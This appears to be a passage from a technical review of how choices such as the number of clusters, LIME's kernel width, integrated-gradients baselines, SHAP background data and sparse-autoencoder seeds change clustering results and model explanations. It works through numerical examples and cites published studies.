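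The choice of distance measure can also change the groups. k-means uses squared straight-line distance, so converting one column from centimetres to millimetres multiplies its contribution to the distance by 100 and may change the groups. Rescaling every column to a similar spread avoids this, but it also gives a column of noise as much influence as an informative one.

### Measuring agreement between two clusterings

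To test whether a setting matters, an analyst needs a way to compare two clusterings. The labels given to groups are arbitrary, so the usual measures are based on pairs of items. Two clusterings agree on a pair if both put the two items in the same group or both put them in different groups.

The six points form 15 pairs. The two best solutions at *k* = 2 both put three pairs together (0 with 1, 5 with 6, and 10 with 11) and both keep four apart (0 and 1 from 10 and 11). They therefore agree on 7 of 15 pairs, or 47%. But two unrelated clusterings would also agree on some pairs by luck, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

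ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*S* is the number of pairs that both clusterings put in the same group. Each clustering also has its own count of pairs it puts in the same group, and *M* is the average of those two counts. *E* is the value of *S* expected if one set of labels were shuffled at random, which is the product of the two counts divided by the total number of pairs. An ARI of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

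In the example, each solution puts 7 pairs together, six from its group of four and one from its group of two. Here *S* = 3, *M* = 7 and *E* = 7 × 7 / 15, or about 3.27. The ARI is −0.27 / 3.73, or about −0.07, so the two solutions agree slightly less than shuffled labels would on average, even though they have exactly the same error.

### Why methods for choosing k disagree

The lowest possible squared error falls as clusters are added, so the elbow method is to plot it against *k* and choose the bend after which extra centres reduce it little. For the six points, the lowest errors at *k* = 1 to 4 are 101.5, 26.5, 1.5 and 1, which gives successive drops of 75, 25 and 0.5. The drops shrink by the largest amount at *k* = 2 (from 75 to 25) but by the largest factor at *k* = 3 (from 25 to 0.5), so two careful readers could find different elbows in the same plot.

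Schubert recommends abandoning the elbow method. The two axes of its plot measure different things, so the angle between two parts of the curve has no fixed meaning. Multiplying all the data by a constant leaves the groups unchanged but changes the number of clusters that most automated elbow detectors return. The curve also looks much the same for data with no groups.

The silhouette score for the six points is highest with three groups (0.79, against 0.58 for two). It can only be computed for two or more groups, so choosing the number with the highest score will always divide the data.

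A third approach repeats the clustering on random subsets of the data, or from different starts, and picks the *k* whose groups agree best. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) surveys the theory behind it. An earlier paper, *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (von Luxburg, 2009), takes into account that k-means gets stuck, and proves that choosing *k* by stability is reasonable. The argument does not establish whether results are stable when *k* is too small, which matters if the last pair in the example is moved to 20 and 21. With *k* = 2, any two starting points then lead to {0, 1, 5, 6} and {20, 21}. With *k* = 3, a start at 0, 20 and 21 gets stuck with 20 and 21 in separate groups, while other starts find the three pairs. Agreement between single runs therefore favours two groups, although the silhouette score is about 0.84 for both the two groups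 and the three pairs.

Schubert ran many criteria on artificial data, and the table gives the *k* that four of them chose. Kneedle is an automated elbow detector, the variance ratio compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, and BIC penalises each additional centre. Two numbers in a cell mean that the chosen *k* depended on the largest *k* in the search.

| Criterion | 25 clusters, some touching | Uniform scatter | One normal distribution |
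|---|---|---|---|
| Kneedle | 8 or 10 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 6 |
| Silhouette | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Variance ratio | 25 | 9 or 20 | 4 |
| BIC (corrected version) | 25 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these answers are wrong, such as four groups in a uniform scatter. Others differ because they depend on different ideas of what a group is. At *k* = 21, the well-separated clusters are split apart and the touching ones are still joined, which is a sensible description of the data if a group must have a gap around it. Schubert also sees a use for *k* = 8, where the broad structure improves most. If a paper reports only "we chose *k* by a standard criterion", readers can't tell which idea of a group it used.

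The choice of *k*, the number of clusters, can decide whether a substantive claim holds. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines an earlier finding that different language models' answers form two clusters when they are asked for a metaphor about time. Every clustering method it tried chose more than two clusters on its 12 baseline topics, and BIC also chose more than two on the original data. To test whether clusters are the right evidence at all, the paper also had a language model label 750 answers by the image each used for time, without using any geometry. One image dominated, followed by a long tail of rarer ones, and the variety was equivalent to about 6.2 equally common images. Dense regions in the space being clustered need not correspond to ideas, so even a well-chosen *k* would not have settled how many ideas the models had.

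### Stability with the right k

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how much clusters change when the data change slightly. They used more than a dozen labelled tables, with 88 items (ceramic samples) to 13,611 items (dry beans) and 4 to 13,244 measurements per item. For each method, they either drew random subsets containing 70% of the items or added random noise, and repeated this 50 times. They compared each pair of subsets on the items they shared. Their measures were the ARI, the Fowlkes–Mallows index, mutual information and the V-measure.

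Clusters were much more stable than the feature-importance rankings in the same study. On average, k-means++ and one form of spectral clustering (which groups items by a network of similarities) were the most stable. Single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest members, was the least stable. The methods' order of stability varied by dataset, with no clear relation to the data's size or shape. Different methods agreed only moderately on the same data, with most adjusted Rand indices (ARIs) around 0.5.

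These results come from favourable conditions. Gan and colleagues set *k* to the true number of classes throughout. For three kinds of hierarchical clustering, they also chose the distance formula whose clusters best matched the true labels, and so used five different formulas across the datasets. An analyst with unlabelled data can do neither, so the study does not show how stable her clusters would be if she had to guess *k*.

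An unstated setting can change what a comparison measures. Gan and colleagues report an ARI of 0.81 between "K-Means" and "K-Means++". They list a k-means++ start for "K-Means++" and no start for "K-Means", but k-means++ is scikit-learn's default. If they kept the default, both names refer to the same method, and the disagreement comes from chance in the starting centres. Their description of k-means mentions random starting centres, so they may have changed the default without listing it.

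Stable clusters were sometimes inaccurate. On 236 bees from nine species, single-linkage clustering gave almost identical groups from one subset to the next (an ARI of 0.993), but those groups matched the species with an ARI of only 0.472. Resampling cannot detect an error that the method makes every time. Accuracy and stability did tend to rise together across the clustering results, so low stability gives some warning of low accuracy. In some cases, accuracy may be low because the measurements contain real groups other than those the labels record.

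### Clusters presented as concepts

Some explanation tools cluster a model's internal activity and present each cluster as a "concept" the model has learned. The number of clusters, *k*, determines how many concepts the reader sees. *MEME* (2020) describes the expected effect, in which concepts go from coarse to finer as *k* increases.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an influential early tool for explaining image classifiers. ACE takes 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The classifier converts every segment into a list of internal activity values, and k-means sorts these lists into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre and discards clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs. It treats each remaining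 cluster as a concept and scores it by how often slightly shifting the classifier's activity towards it makes the class more likely.

Ghorbani and colleagues report that they used 25 clusters and list the alternatives they tested. One alternative, affinity propagation, determines the number of clusters automatically. It typically produced 30 to 70, which needed a second round of merging. They write that k-means with 25 clusters gave the best results, but they don't say what "best" meant or which other values of *k* they tried.

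For one class, ACE returned three ocean concepts (wavy, calm and shiny water), all with similarly high importance. A lower *k* might have merged them, and a reader would then have seen one important concept instead of three. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the three should be one concept. Their test with human participants could not settle this. Participants correctly picked the odd image out of six 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled ones. That is good evidence that each cluster is coherent, but wavy, calm and shiny water would each pass the test whether or not the network distinguishes them.

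CoCoA, a recent tool for language models trained on computer code, has the same dependence on a larger scale. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) collected the internal activity for roughly 310,000 tokens (fragments of code) and sorted it into 350 clusters. They set this number empirically, adapting an earlier procedure, and report that the elbow method showed no clear bend across the model's layers. Reporting the failed elbow is more informative than reporting 350 alone, because readers then know that the error curve does not single out this number. They do not list the other values they tried in the main text, or describe there how the concepts changed.

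Several of Sharma and colleagues' results depend on the number of clusters, *k*. In 328 of one model's 350 clusters, at least 90% of the tokens shared a grammatical role. The share of clusters this uniform would tend to rise with *k*, since smaller groups are purer, and it would reach 100% if every token had its own cluster. It is therefore hard to compare with results from a tool that uses a different *k*. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether clusters survive changes to the code that preserve its meaning. Membership changed by about 29% on average, and by up to 47% when they reordered statements. They kept *k* at 350 throughout, so the test covers changes to the input but not to *k*.

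The number of clusters also affects explanations of single predictions. If CoCoA finds that a less-than sign led a model to identify a program's language, it uses the sign's cluster to explain why. In one case, the cluster showed that the sign was part of PHP's opening tag rather than a comparison. With fewer clusters, both uses might fall into one group, and the explanation would lose this useful distinction.

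Other tools handle *k* in different ways. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses 400 clusters in its version of LACOAT, a related tool for text. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses five because more clusters mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the average score. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) lets the user choose. Replacing clustering does not necessarily remove the setting. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains a network to assign tokens to a list of codes, but someone still has to choose the number of codes.

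### Clustering on top of a map

Many analysts reduce their data to two dimensions before clustering the points. The cluster labels then depend on the map's perplexity or neighbour count, starting layout and seed, as well as on *k* and the starting centres. Combining four perplexities, three map seeds, five values of *k* and three sets of starting centres gives 180 possible sets of labels.

At perplexity 2, t-SNE draws clumps from a random cloud of points that has no real groups. Running k-means on the map would divide these clumps neatly, and their silhouette score would be high if the analyst computed it from distances on the map. Tuning *k* on the map can therefore make the final picture more convincing without testing whether the original data contain groups.

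Gan and colleagues tested this two-step procedure by reducing each dataset to two dimensions and applying hierarchical clustering. Cluster labels based on different reduction methods agreed moderately, again with most ARIs around 0.5. t-SNE and UMAP recovered the known classes well in a set of tumour samples but poorly in single-cell data. For one set of breast cancer samples, no reduction method produced clusters that matched the known classes better than chance, yet the cluster labels were still moderately stable. The study used only one combination of settings for each reduction method (for UMAP, 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1), so these figures measure sensitivity to the data, not to perplexity or neighbour count.

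The groups found also depend on which reduction and clustering methods are combined. *GCExplainer* (2021), a tool for models that process networks, paired several reduction methods with three clustering methods and counted how many expected concepts each pairing recovered. Pairings with k-means recovered the most, but the paper cautions that the clustering methods used different numbers of clusters, which affected the counts.

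An analyst who clusters a map can check the result by clustering the original data with the same *k* and computing the ARI between the two sets of labels. A low value shows that the map influenced the groups, but not which set is wrong. To test stability, she also has to redraw the map for each subset of the data, because resampling the dots of a finished map tests only the clustering.

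## How sampling width and baseline change feature attributions

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant wants to know why. A feature attribution tool would give her a score for each item in her record, such as her income or the length of the loan. The tool computes these scores by comparing the model's output for her record with its output for other records, which the tool's settings determine. LIME uses random variations on her own record, integrated gradients uses a reference record, and SHAP uses the records of other people.

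### How LIME computes its scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which explains a single prediction by any model without access to the model's internals. The program first makes many altered copies of the input by removing random words from a text or greying out random segments (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in a photograph. It then runs the model on every copy and gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/ν²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and ν is the sampling width, which most papers call the kernel width. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted outputs and presents the coefficients as attribution scores. Someone has to choose the width, the number of copies and, for images, how to cut the picture into segments.

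Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME would probably reveal a fault this obvious under many settings, but the settings matter more when a feature's effect changes direction.

Take a model with one input, *f*(*x*) = *x* − *x*³/2, and explain its output at *x* = 0. Suppose the copies lie at −2, −1, 1 and 2, where the outputs are 2, −0.5, 0.5 and −2. The curve rises near 0 and falls further out. The copies are symmetric, so the best line passes through the origin, and its slope is

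(0.5*w*₁ − 4*w*₂) / (*w*₁ + 4*w*₂)

where *w*₁ is the weight of each copy at ±1 and *w*₂ the weight of each copy at ±2.

| Width ν | Weight at ±1 | Weight at ±2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.0008 | +0.47 |
| 1.2 | 0.499 | 0.062 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.368 | −0.48 |

An analyst who used a width of 0.75 would report that the feature raises the output. At 1.2 the feature would seem to have no effect, and at 2 it would seem to lower the output. Each line is the best fit for its own weights, so none is a mistake. Narrowing the width does not recover the true slope at 0, which is 1, because the nearest copies are at ±1 and a line through them has a slope of 0.5.

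According to *Green LIME* (2025), the width should be small if the model's output is highly non-linear. But analysts usually use LIME because they don't know how the model behaves, so they can't easily tell how small the width should be. Practice varies widely. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 copies, both far below LIME's defaults for tables. The widths are not strictly comparable, though, because programs can measure distance differently.

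### A width that hides a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied LIME on linear models, where the right answer is known. For tabular data, LIME divides each column into four bins at the quartiles. It then fits a stand-in model to perturbed copies of the input, using only whether each copy's value falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the average coefficient that LIME gives each feature. These averages are proportional to the linear model's own coefficients, and are zero for features the model ignores. Random deviations from the formula shrink with the square root of the number of copies, so using four times as many copies halves them.

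They also found that LIME can drop a feature that matters. They tested it on *f* = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight further features that the model did not use, and ran LIME 20 times with 10,000 copies each. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for *x*₁ and −4.1 for *x*₂. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for *x*₂ fell to zero, although the model relies on both features equally. The coefficient for *x*₁ stayed non-zero, so the width was not too small to detect anything at all.

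This follows from the formula. After weighting, the copies' values in a column centre on a point between the column's average and the original value. A larger width moves this point towards the average. If the point is exactly in the middle of the original value's box, copies inside and outside the box have the same average value, so whether a copy is in the box makes no difference to the fit.

For example, a column might have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with an original value of 0.5 in a box that runs from 0 to 0.67. The feature then disappears from the explanation at a width of about 0.7. If the model multiplies this column by 10, the formula gives a coefficient of about +1.3 at a width of 1 and about −1.1 at a width of 0.5. More copies would make both numbers more precise but would not bring them closer together.

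This derivation weights copies by their actual distance, while standard LIME measures distance by how many boxes differ. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) covers the standard version. With enough copies, LIME's coefficients again settle on values that depend explicitly on the settings. They remain proportional to the model's own coefficients when the model is linear, but for models that divide the data into regions, as decision trees do, LIME produces artefacts that can mislead.

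In 2020, Garreau and von Luxburg knew of no well-founded rule for choosing the width. Later tools automate the choice. OptiLIME, for example, described in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), looks for the width that best balances stable explanations with a good fit to the model. This makes the choice repeatable, but the user still has to accept a judgment about how much fit to give up for stability.

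### Seeds and segments in image explanations

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much such choices affect attributions for photographs. They tested seven attribution methods on 1,735 images and four classifiers: two standard networks from the mid-2010s, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small pixel changes.

For LIME, Bansal and colleagues cut each image into 50 segments and compared the heat map from seed 0 with those from seeds 1 to 4, changing nothing else. Their main measure, structural similarity, is 1 for identical images. It averaged between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the classifier, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise. Another measure, which compares the outlines in two heat maps, gave much higher agreement. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the segment boundaries, which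 impose the same visual structure on every heat map. Two heat maps can therefore look alike at a glance even when they attribute the prediction to different segments.

They also asked which settings affect the quality of an explanation. One of their tests, insertion, starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the scores are good, the model's confidence should rise quickly. Changing the number of segments made LIME's insertion scores vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

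That ratio applies to dataset averages. Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores of all 1,735 images before comparing seeds, so most of the random variation in individual images cancelled out. Changing the number of segments probably shifts the scores of many images in the same direction, and averaging does not remove such a shift. For single images, the insertion score varied across seeds by about 0.04 to 0.05, on averages of 0.38 to 0.72. The ratio therefore understates how much the seed matters when explaining a single image.

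Another method slides a grey square across the image and records how far the model's confidence drops. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels left the heat map blank, because enough of the ball remained visible for the model to recognise it. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large squares produced a highlighted region bigger than the ball. A blank map correctly shows that the model does not depend on any single region the size of the square, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the ball.

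How much the settings matter also depends on the classifier. Across the settings that Bansal and colleagues compared, explanation quality varied 2.4 times less for the two classifiers that resist changes to individual pixels than for the ordinary ones. But LIME's heat maps, which are made by hiding whole segments, were not consistently more stable for the resistant classifiers.

### Integrated gradients and its baseline

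Integrated gradients needs access to the model's gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input value changes slightly. A gradient at the input alone can mislead. Once a model is certain that a photograph shows a goldfinch, small changes to the bird barely affect the output, and its pixels would appear unimportant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and moving in a straight line to the real input. They add up the gradients along the way. The score for feature *i* is

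(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where *x* is the input, *x*′ the baseline and α the fraction of the path covered. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. They divide up a difference, so they have no meaning until someone has chosen both ends.

The function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both features rise together and each gets an attribution of 0.5. With a baseline of (2, 0), the path passes through the points (2 − α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for *x*₁ equals *x*₂, which averages 0.5 along the path, and *x*₁ changes by −1, so its attribution is −0.5. The gradient for *x*₂ equals *x*₁, which averages 1.5, and *x*₂ changes by +1, so its attribution is 1.5.

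| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. All three baselines pass this check, but whether *x*₁ appears to have helped, hurt or made no difference still depends on which one is used.

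*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, LIME's score for a segment resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels. The grey that LIME paints over a hidden segment therefore plays much the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients.

### Looking for a better baseline

A feature whose value equals the baseline always gets a score of zero, as in the middle row of the table. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) demonstrated the consequences in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, using the image classifier Inception V4. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the prediction "killer whale". The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. With a baseline of zeros, a blood sugar of zero would get a score of zero, even though it would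 be fatal.

Each alternative baseline has its own bias. The image furthest from the original in colour avoids the blind spot for pixels that match the baseline, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise may match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines reduces that problem, but the analyst must then choose a distribution to draw them from, such as the training data.

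Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the model's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Such a test has to replace the removed pixels with something, so it needs its own baseline and may favour explanations that use a similar one. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

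Judging heat maps by eye can also mislead. In one experiment, researchers altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the answer, then trained a network on them to over 99% accuracy. The attribution method correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector produced a heat map that followed the digit and looked more sensible.

Research from 2026 confirms that the baseline still matters and offers partial remedies. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. It also tested GIG, an existing variant that takes a different path from baseline to input, and its own variant, SIG, whose path adds an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. It scored the attributions with DiffID, which is higher when confidence rises quickly as important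 pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed.

| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| SIG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The original method scored almost twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a black one. GIG scored higher than the original method with a black baseline but lower with a blurred one. A paper that compares methods using only one baseline may therefore reach a conclusion that another baseline would reverse. SIG's average score varied much less, but its heat maps for individual photographs may still have changed.

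*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines with another revised method and found that their effects depended on the classifier. Which baseline did better also depended on the measure of quality. For the classifier EVA-02, a baseline made by shuffling windows of the image beat a baseline of zeros on AIC, which tracks the model's accuracy on partly restored images (0.913 against 0.891). It did worse on a test that deletes pixels (0.659 against 0.537, where lower is better). Neither this study nor the one on SIG supports a single default for every model.

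### Whose records SHAP uses

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a payoff among players by averaging what each player adds to every possible group of the others. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP substitutes values from a set of other records, called the background data, and averages the resulting outputs.

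For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1), SHAP with a single background record of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 0.5. With a record of (2, 0), it gives *x*₁ a score of −0.5 and *x*₂ a score of 1.5. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for these baselines. With both records in the background, SHAP averages the two results, giving *x*₁ a score of 0 and *x*₂ a score of 1. A reader might conclude that *x*₁ is irrelevant, when it raises the output in one comparison and lowers it in the other. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any single record, but they still depend on which records are in the background.

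Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that this can give credit to features that played no part in a prediction. Suppose the bank's model uses one formula for employees and another for the self-employed, and only the second includes business debt. The applicant is an employee. If the background contains self-employed people, some of the combined records have their employment status and her other details. The model applies the second formula to those records, so her business debt gets a score unless it equals the average. Amoukou and Brunel treat this as a fundamental flaw because it remains even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. However, if every background record belongs to an employee, the score for business debt is exactly zero, so the spurious credit in this example comes from including self-employed people in the background.

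Analysts usually draw a small random sample of records, because each additional record slows the computation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested samples of 100 records, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials, using five seeds and four datasets ranging from 392 to 45,960 records. In a German credit dataset, a model confidently rejected one applicant. One run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another run on the same model and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

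Such disagreements were common, even for confident predictions. The usual measure of distance between two sets of scores can miss them, because small changes in the scores may reorder the top features. Hwang and colleagues could not control every random choice in the software, so the sample of records may not account for all the variation. Repeating the runs is also slow, as one pass over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

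*RelShap* (2026) argues that taking background records from the training data rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference if the two have similar distributions. But the scores can change substantially if someone skews or manipulates the background. For example, a bank could make income seem less important by comparing each applicant with people who earn about the same.

### Sampling noise and changed questions

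Some of these disagreements are noise, which more computation would remove. Suppose LIME explains the cubic model at a width of 2 using ten copies drawn at random from the four positions, and the copies at each distance happen to be split evenly between the two sides. If six land at ±1 and four at ±2, the slope is −0.34. If four land at ±1 and six at ±2, it is −0.61. With thousands of copies, about half will land at each distance and the slope will settle near −0.48. At a width of 0.75 it will settle near +0.47, so adding copies will not remove the disagreement between the two widths.

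An analyst can separate the two kinds of variation by rerunning the tool with several seeds before changing anything else. If the top features change from seed to seed, she needs more copies or a larger background sample. Once the runs agree, a difference that appears only when she changes the width or baseline comes from asking a different question.

Hwang and colleagues make the same distinction for SHAP by treating the background as part of what an analyst is estimating. Different random samples of the training data give estimates of the same scores, with different amounts of error. Replacing the sample with k-means cluster centres, another common option, made SHAP's results more consistent from run to run, but they could differ sharply from scores computed with the full training data. An analyst who checked only consistency would have preferred the cluster centres without noticing that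 they changed the quantity being estimated.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls dependence on a baseline mathematically necessary, because a method that explains a difference needs something to compare the input with. This dependence is therefore not a defect in itself. The rejected applicant might ask why she scored lower than the average applicant, or lower than approved applicants. Both questions are legitimate, and their answers may well differ. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that researchers in particle physics obtained more meaningful scores when they averaged over ordinary background events than when they used a baseline of zeros. They wanted to know what distinguishes an unusual event from ordinary ones, and a baseline of zeros does not represent an ordinary event.

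*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines to explain how a model detects depression from brain recordings. A baseline of zeros represents no signal. A baseline of random noise keeps the recordings' mean and variance but destroys their patterns over time, so it is suited to testing whether those patterns matter. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a realistic input on the model's decision boundary, where the model is undecided between two answers, so that the scores explain why it chose one answer over the other.

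This defence requires the analyst to say which question she is asking and why it suits her purpose. Reporting "a baseline of zeros" lets others repeat her calculation but doesn't explain why zero is a sensible comparison for blood sugar. If she kept the software's default, she may never have considered this. Ideally, she should choose the comparison before seeing the scores.

The defence is less convincing for LIME's width. A doctor can explain why she compares a patient with healthy people of the same age, but few users could explain why their question calls for a width of 0.75 rather than 0.65. In the example with the quartile boxes, the score changes sign between those two values. An analyst who cannot justify a particular width could compute the scores across a range of widths and report only the signs and rankings that are the same at every width tested.

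## How size, sparsity and random seed change the features a sparse autoencoder finds

LIME and SHAP score inputs that already have names, such as an applicant's income or a word in a newsgroup post. A language model's internal activity has no named parts, so a sparse autoencoder learns a list of features from it, and researchers then try to work out what each feature means. The autoencoder's settings therefore affect which features are on the list, as well as how important each one looks.

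### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single numbers in a layer are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers in a layer, and that a layer can represent far more directions than it has numbers. At the word "Canada", the layer's activity might be the sum of the directions for "country", "North America" and "noun". A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions from such sums.

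It has two parts. The encoder takes the activity *x* at one token and computes an activation *z*ᵢ for each latent. None of the activations is negative, and most are zero. The decoder stores a direction *d*ᵢ for each latent and rebuilds the activity as

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *b* is a constant and *n* is the number of latents. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise

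‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, so that each token uses only a few latents. This is the original ReLU autoencoder, named after the function that sets negative activations to zero. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations at each token. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across many tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

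The dictionary size, *n*, is the maximum number of directions the autoencoder can learn. The sparsity setting, λ or *k*, controls L0, the average number of those directions it uses per token. The seed determines the random weights that training starts from and, as with k-means, different starts can lead to different solutions.

To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. A language model can then test the description by using it to predict which other texts activate the latent. The share of correct predictions is the detection score. Some researchers also map the latents' directions with UMAP, and the map depends on UMAP's settings as well as the autoencoder's.

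### Two seeds, two lists

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seeds.

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they must be paired up before the lists can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the latents once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of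 at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than two random directions usually are in 768 dimensions, where their cosine is rarely above 0.1.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. In a larger test, which used 131,000 latents on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The effect appeared in several layers of three language models and with two training datasets. In Pythia, overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

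Training more autoencoders reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, so adding seeds might never produce a complete list of features, though this extrapolates from only nine runs.

Unmatched latents had lower detection scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably not have found the citation latent.

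The overlap in latents between seeds rose with longer training and fell with more latents or a higher *k*. On GPT-2, it was higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. This may explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2, found more than 90% overlap.

An unreported seed can also make results look more general than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

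*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs and can achieve it. With suitable design choices, its TopK autoencoders reached 0.80 on a measure based on the average similarity of paired features. This score is not directly comparable with the 42%, because an average of 0.80 could mean that all pairs are fairly similar, or that most are nearly identical and the rest unrelated.

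### Features that come back

A single percentage for the whole list doesn't show which features to trust. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated each feature's chance of reappearing under a different seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, changing only the seed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The estimate is that count divided by 95, so a feature with a match in 76 of them would get 0.8.

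The average was about 0.75. They called a feature stable if its estimate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their comparison of autoencoder types, 52% of the features in this setup were stable and 10% were unstable. Their comparison of dictionary sizes gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and size. Agreement was higher than in Pythia, but the model was different, the dictionary was half the size, and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

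Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They switched off random groups of features, then measured the reconstruction error and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the reconstruction. They removed more unstable features because these were active less often (at 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features).

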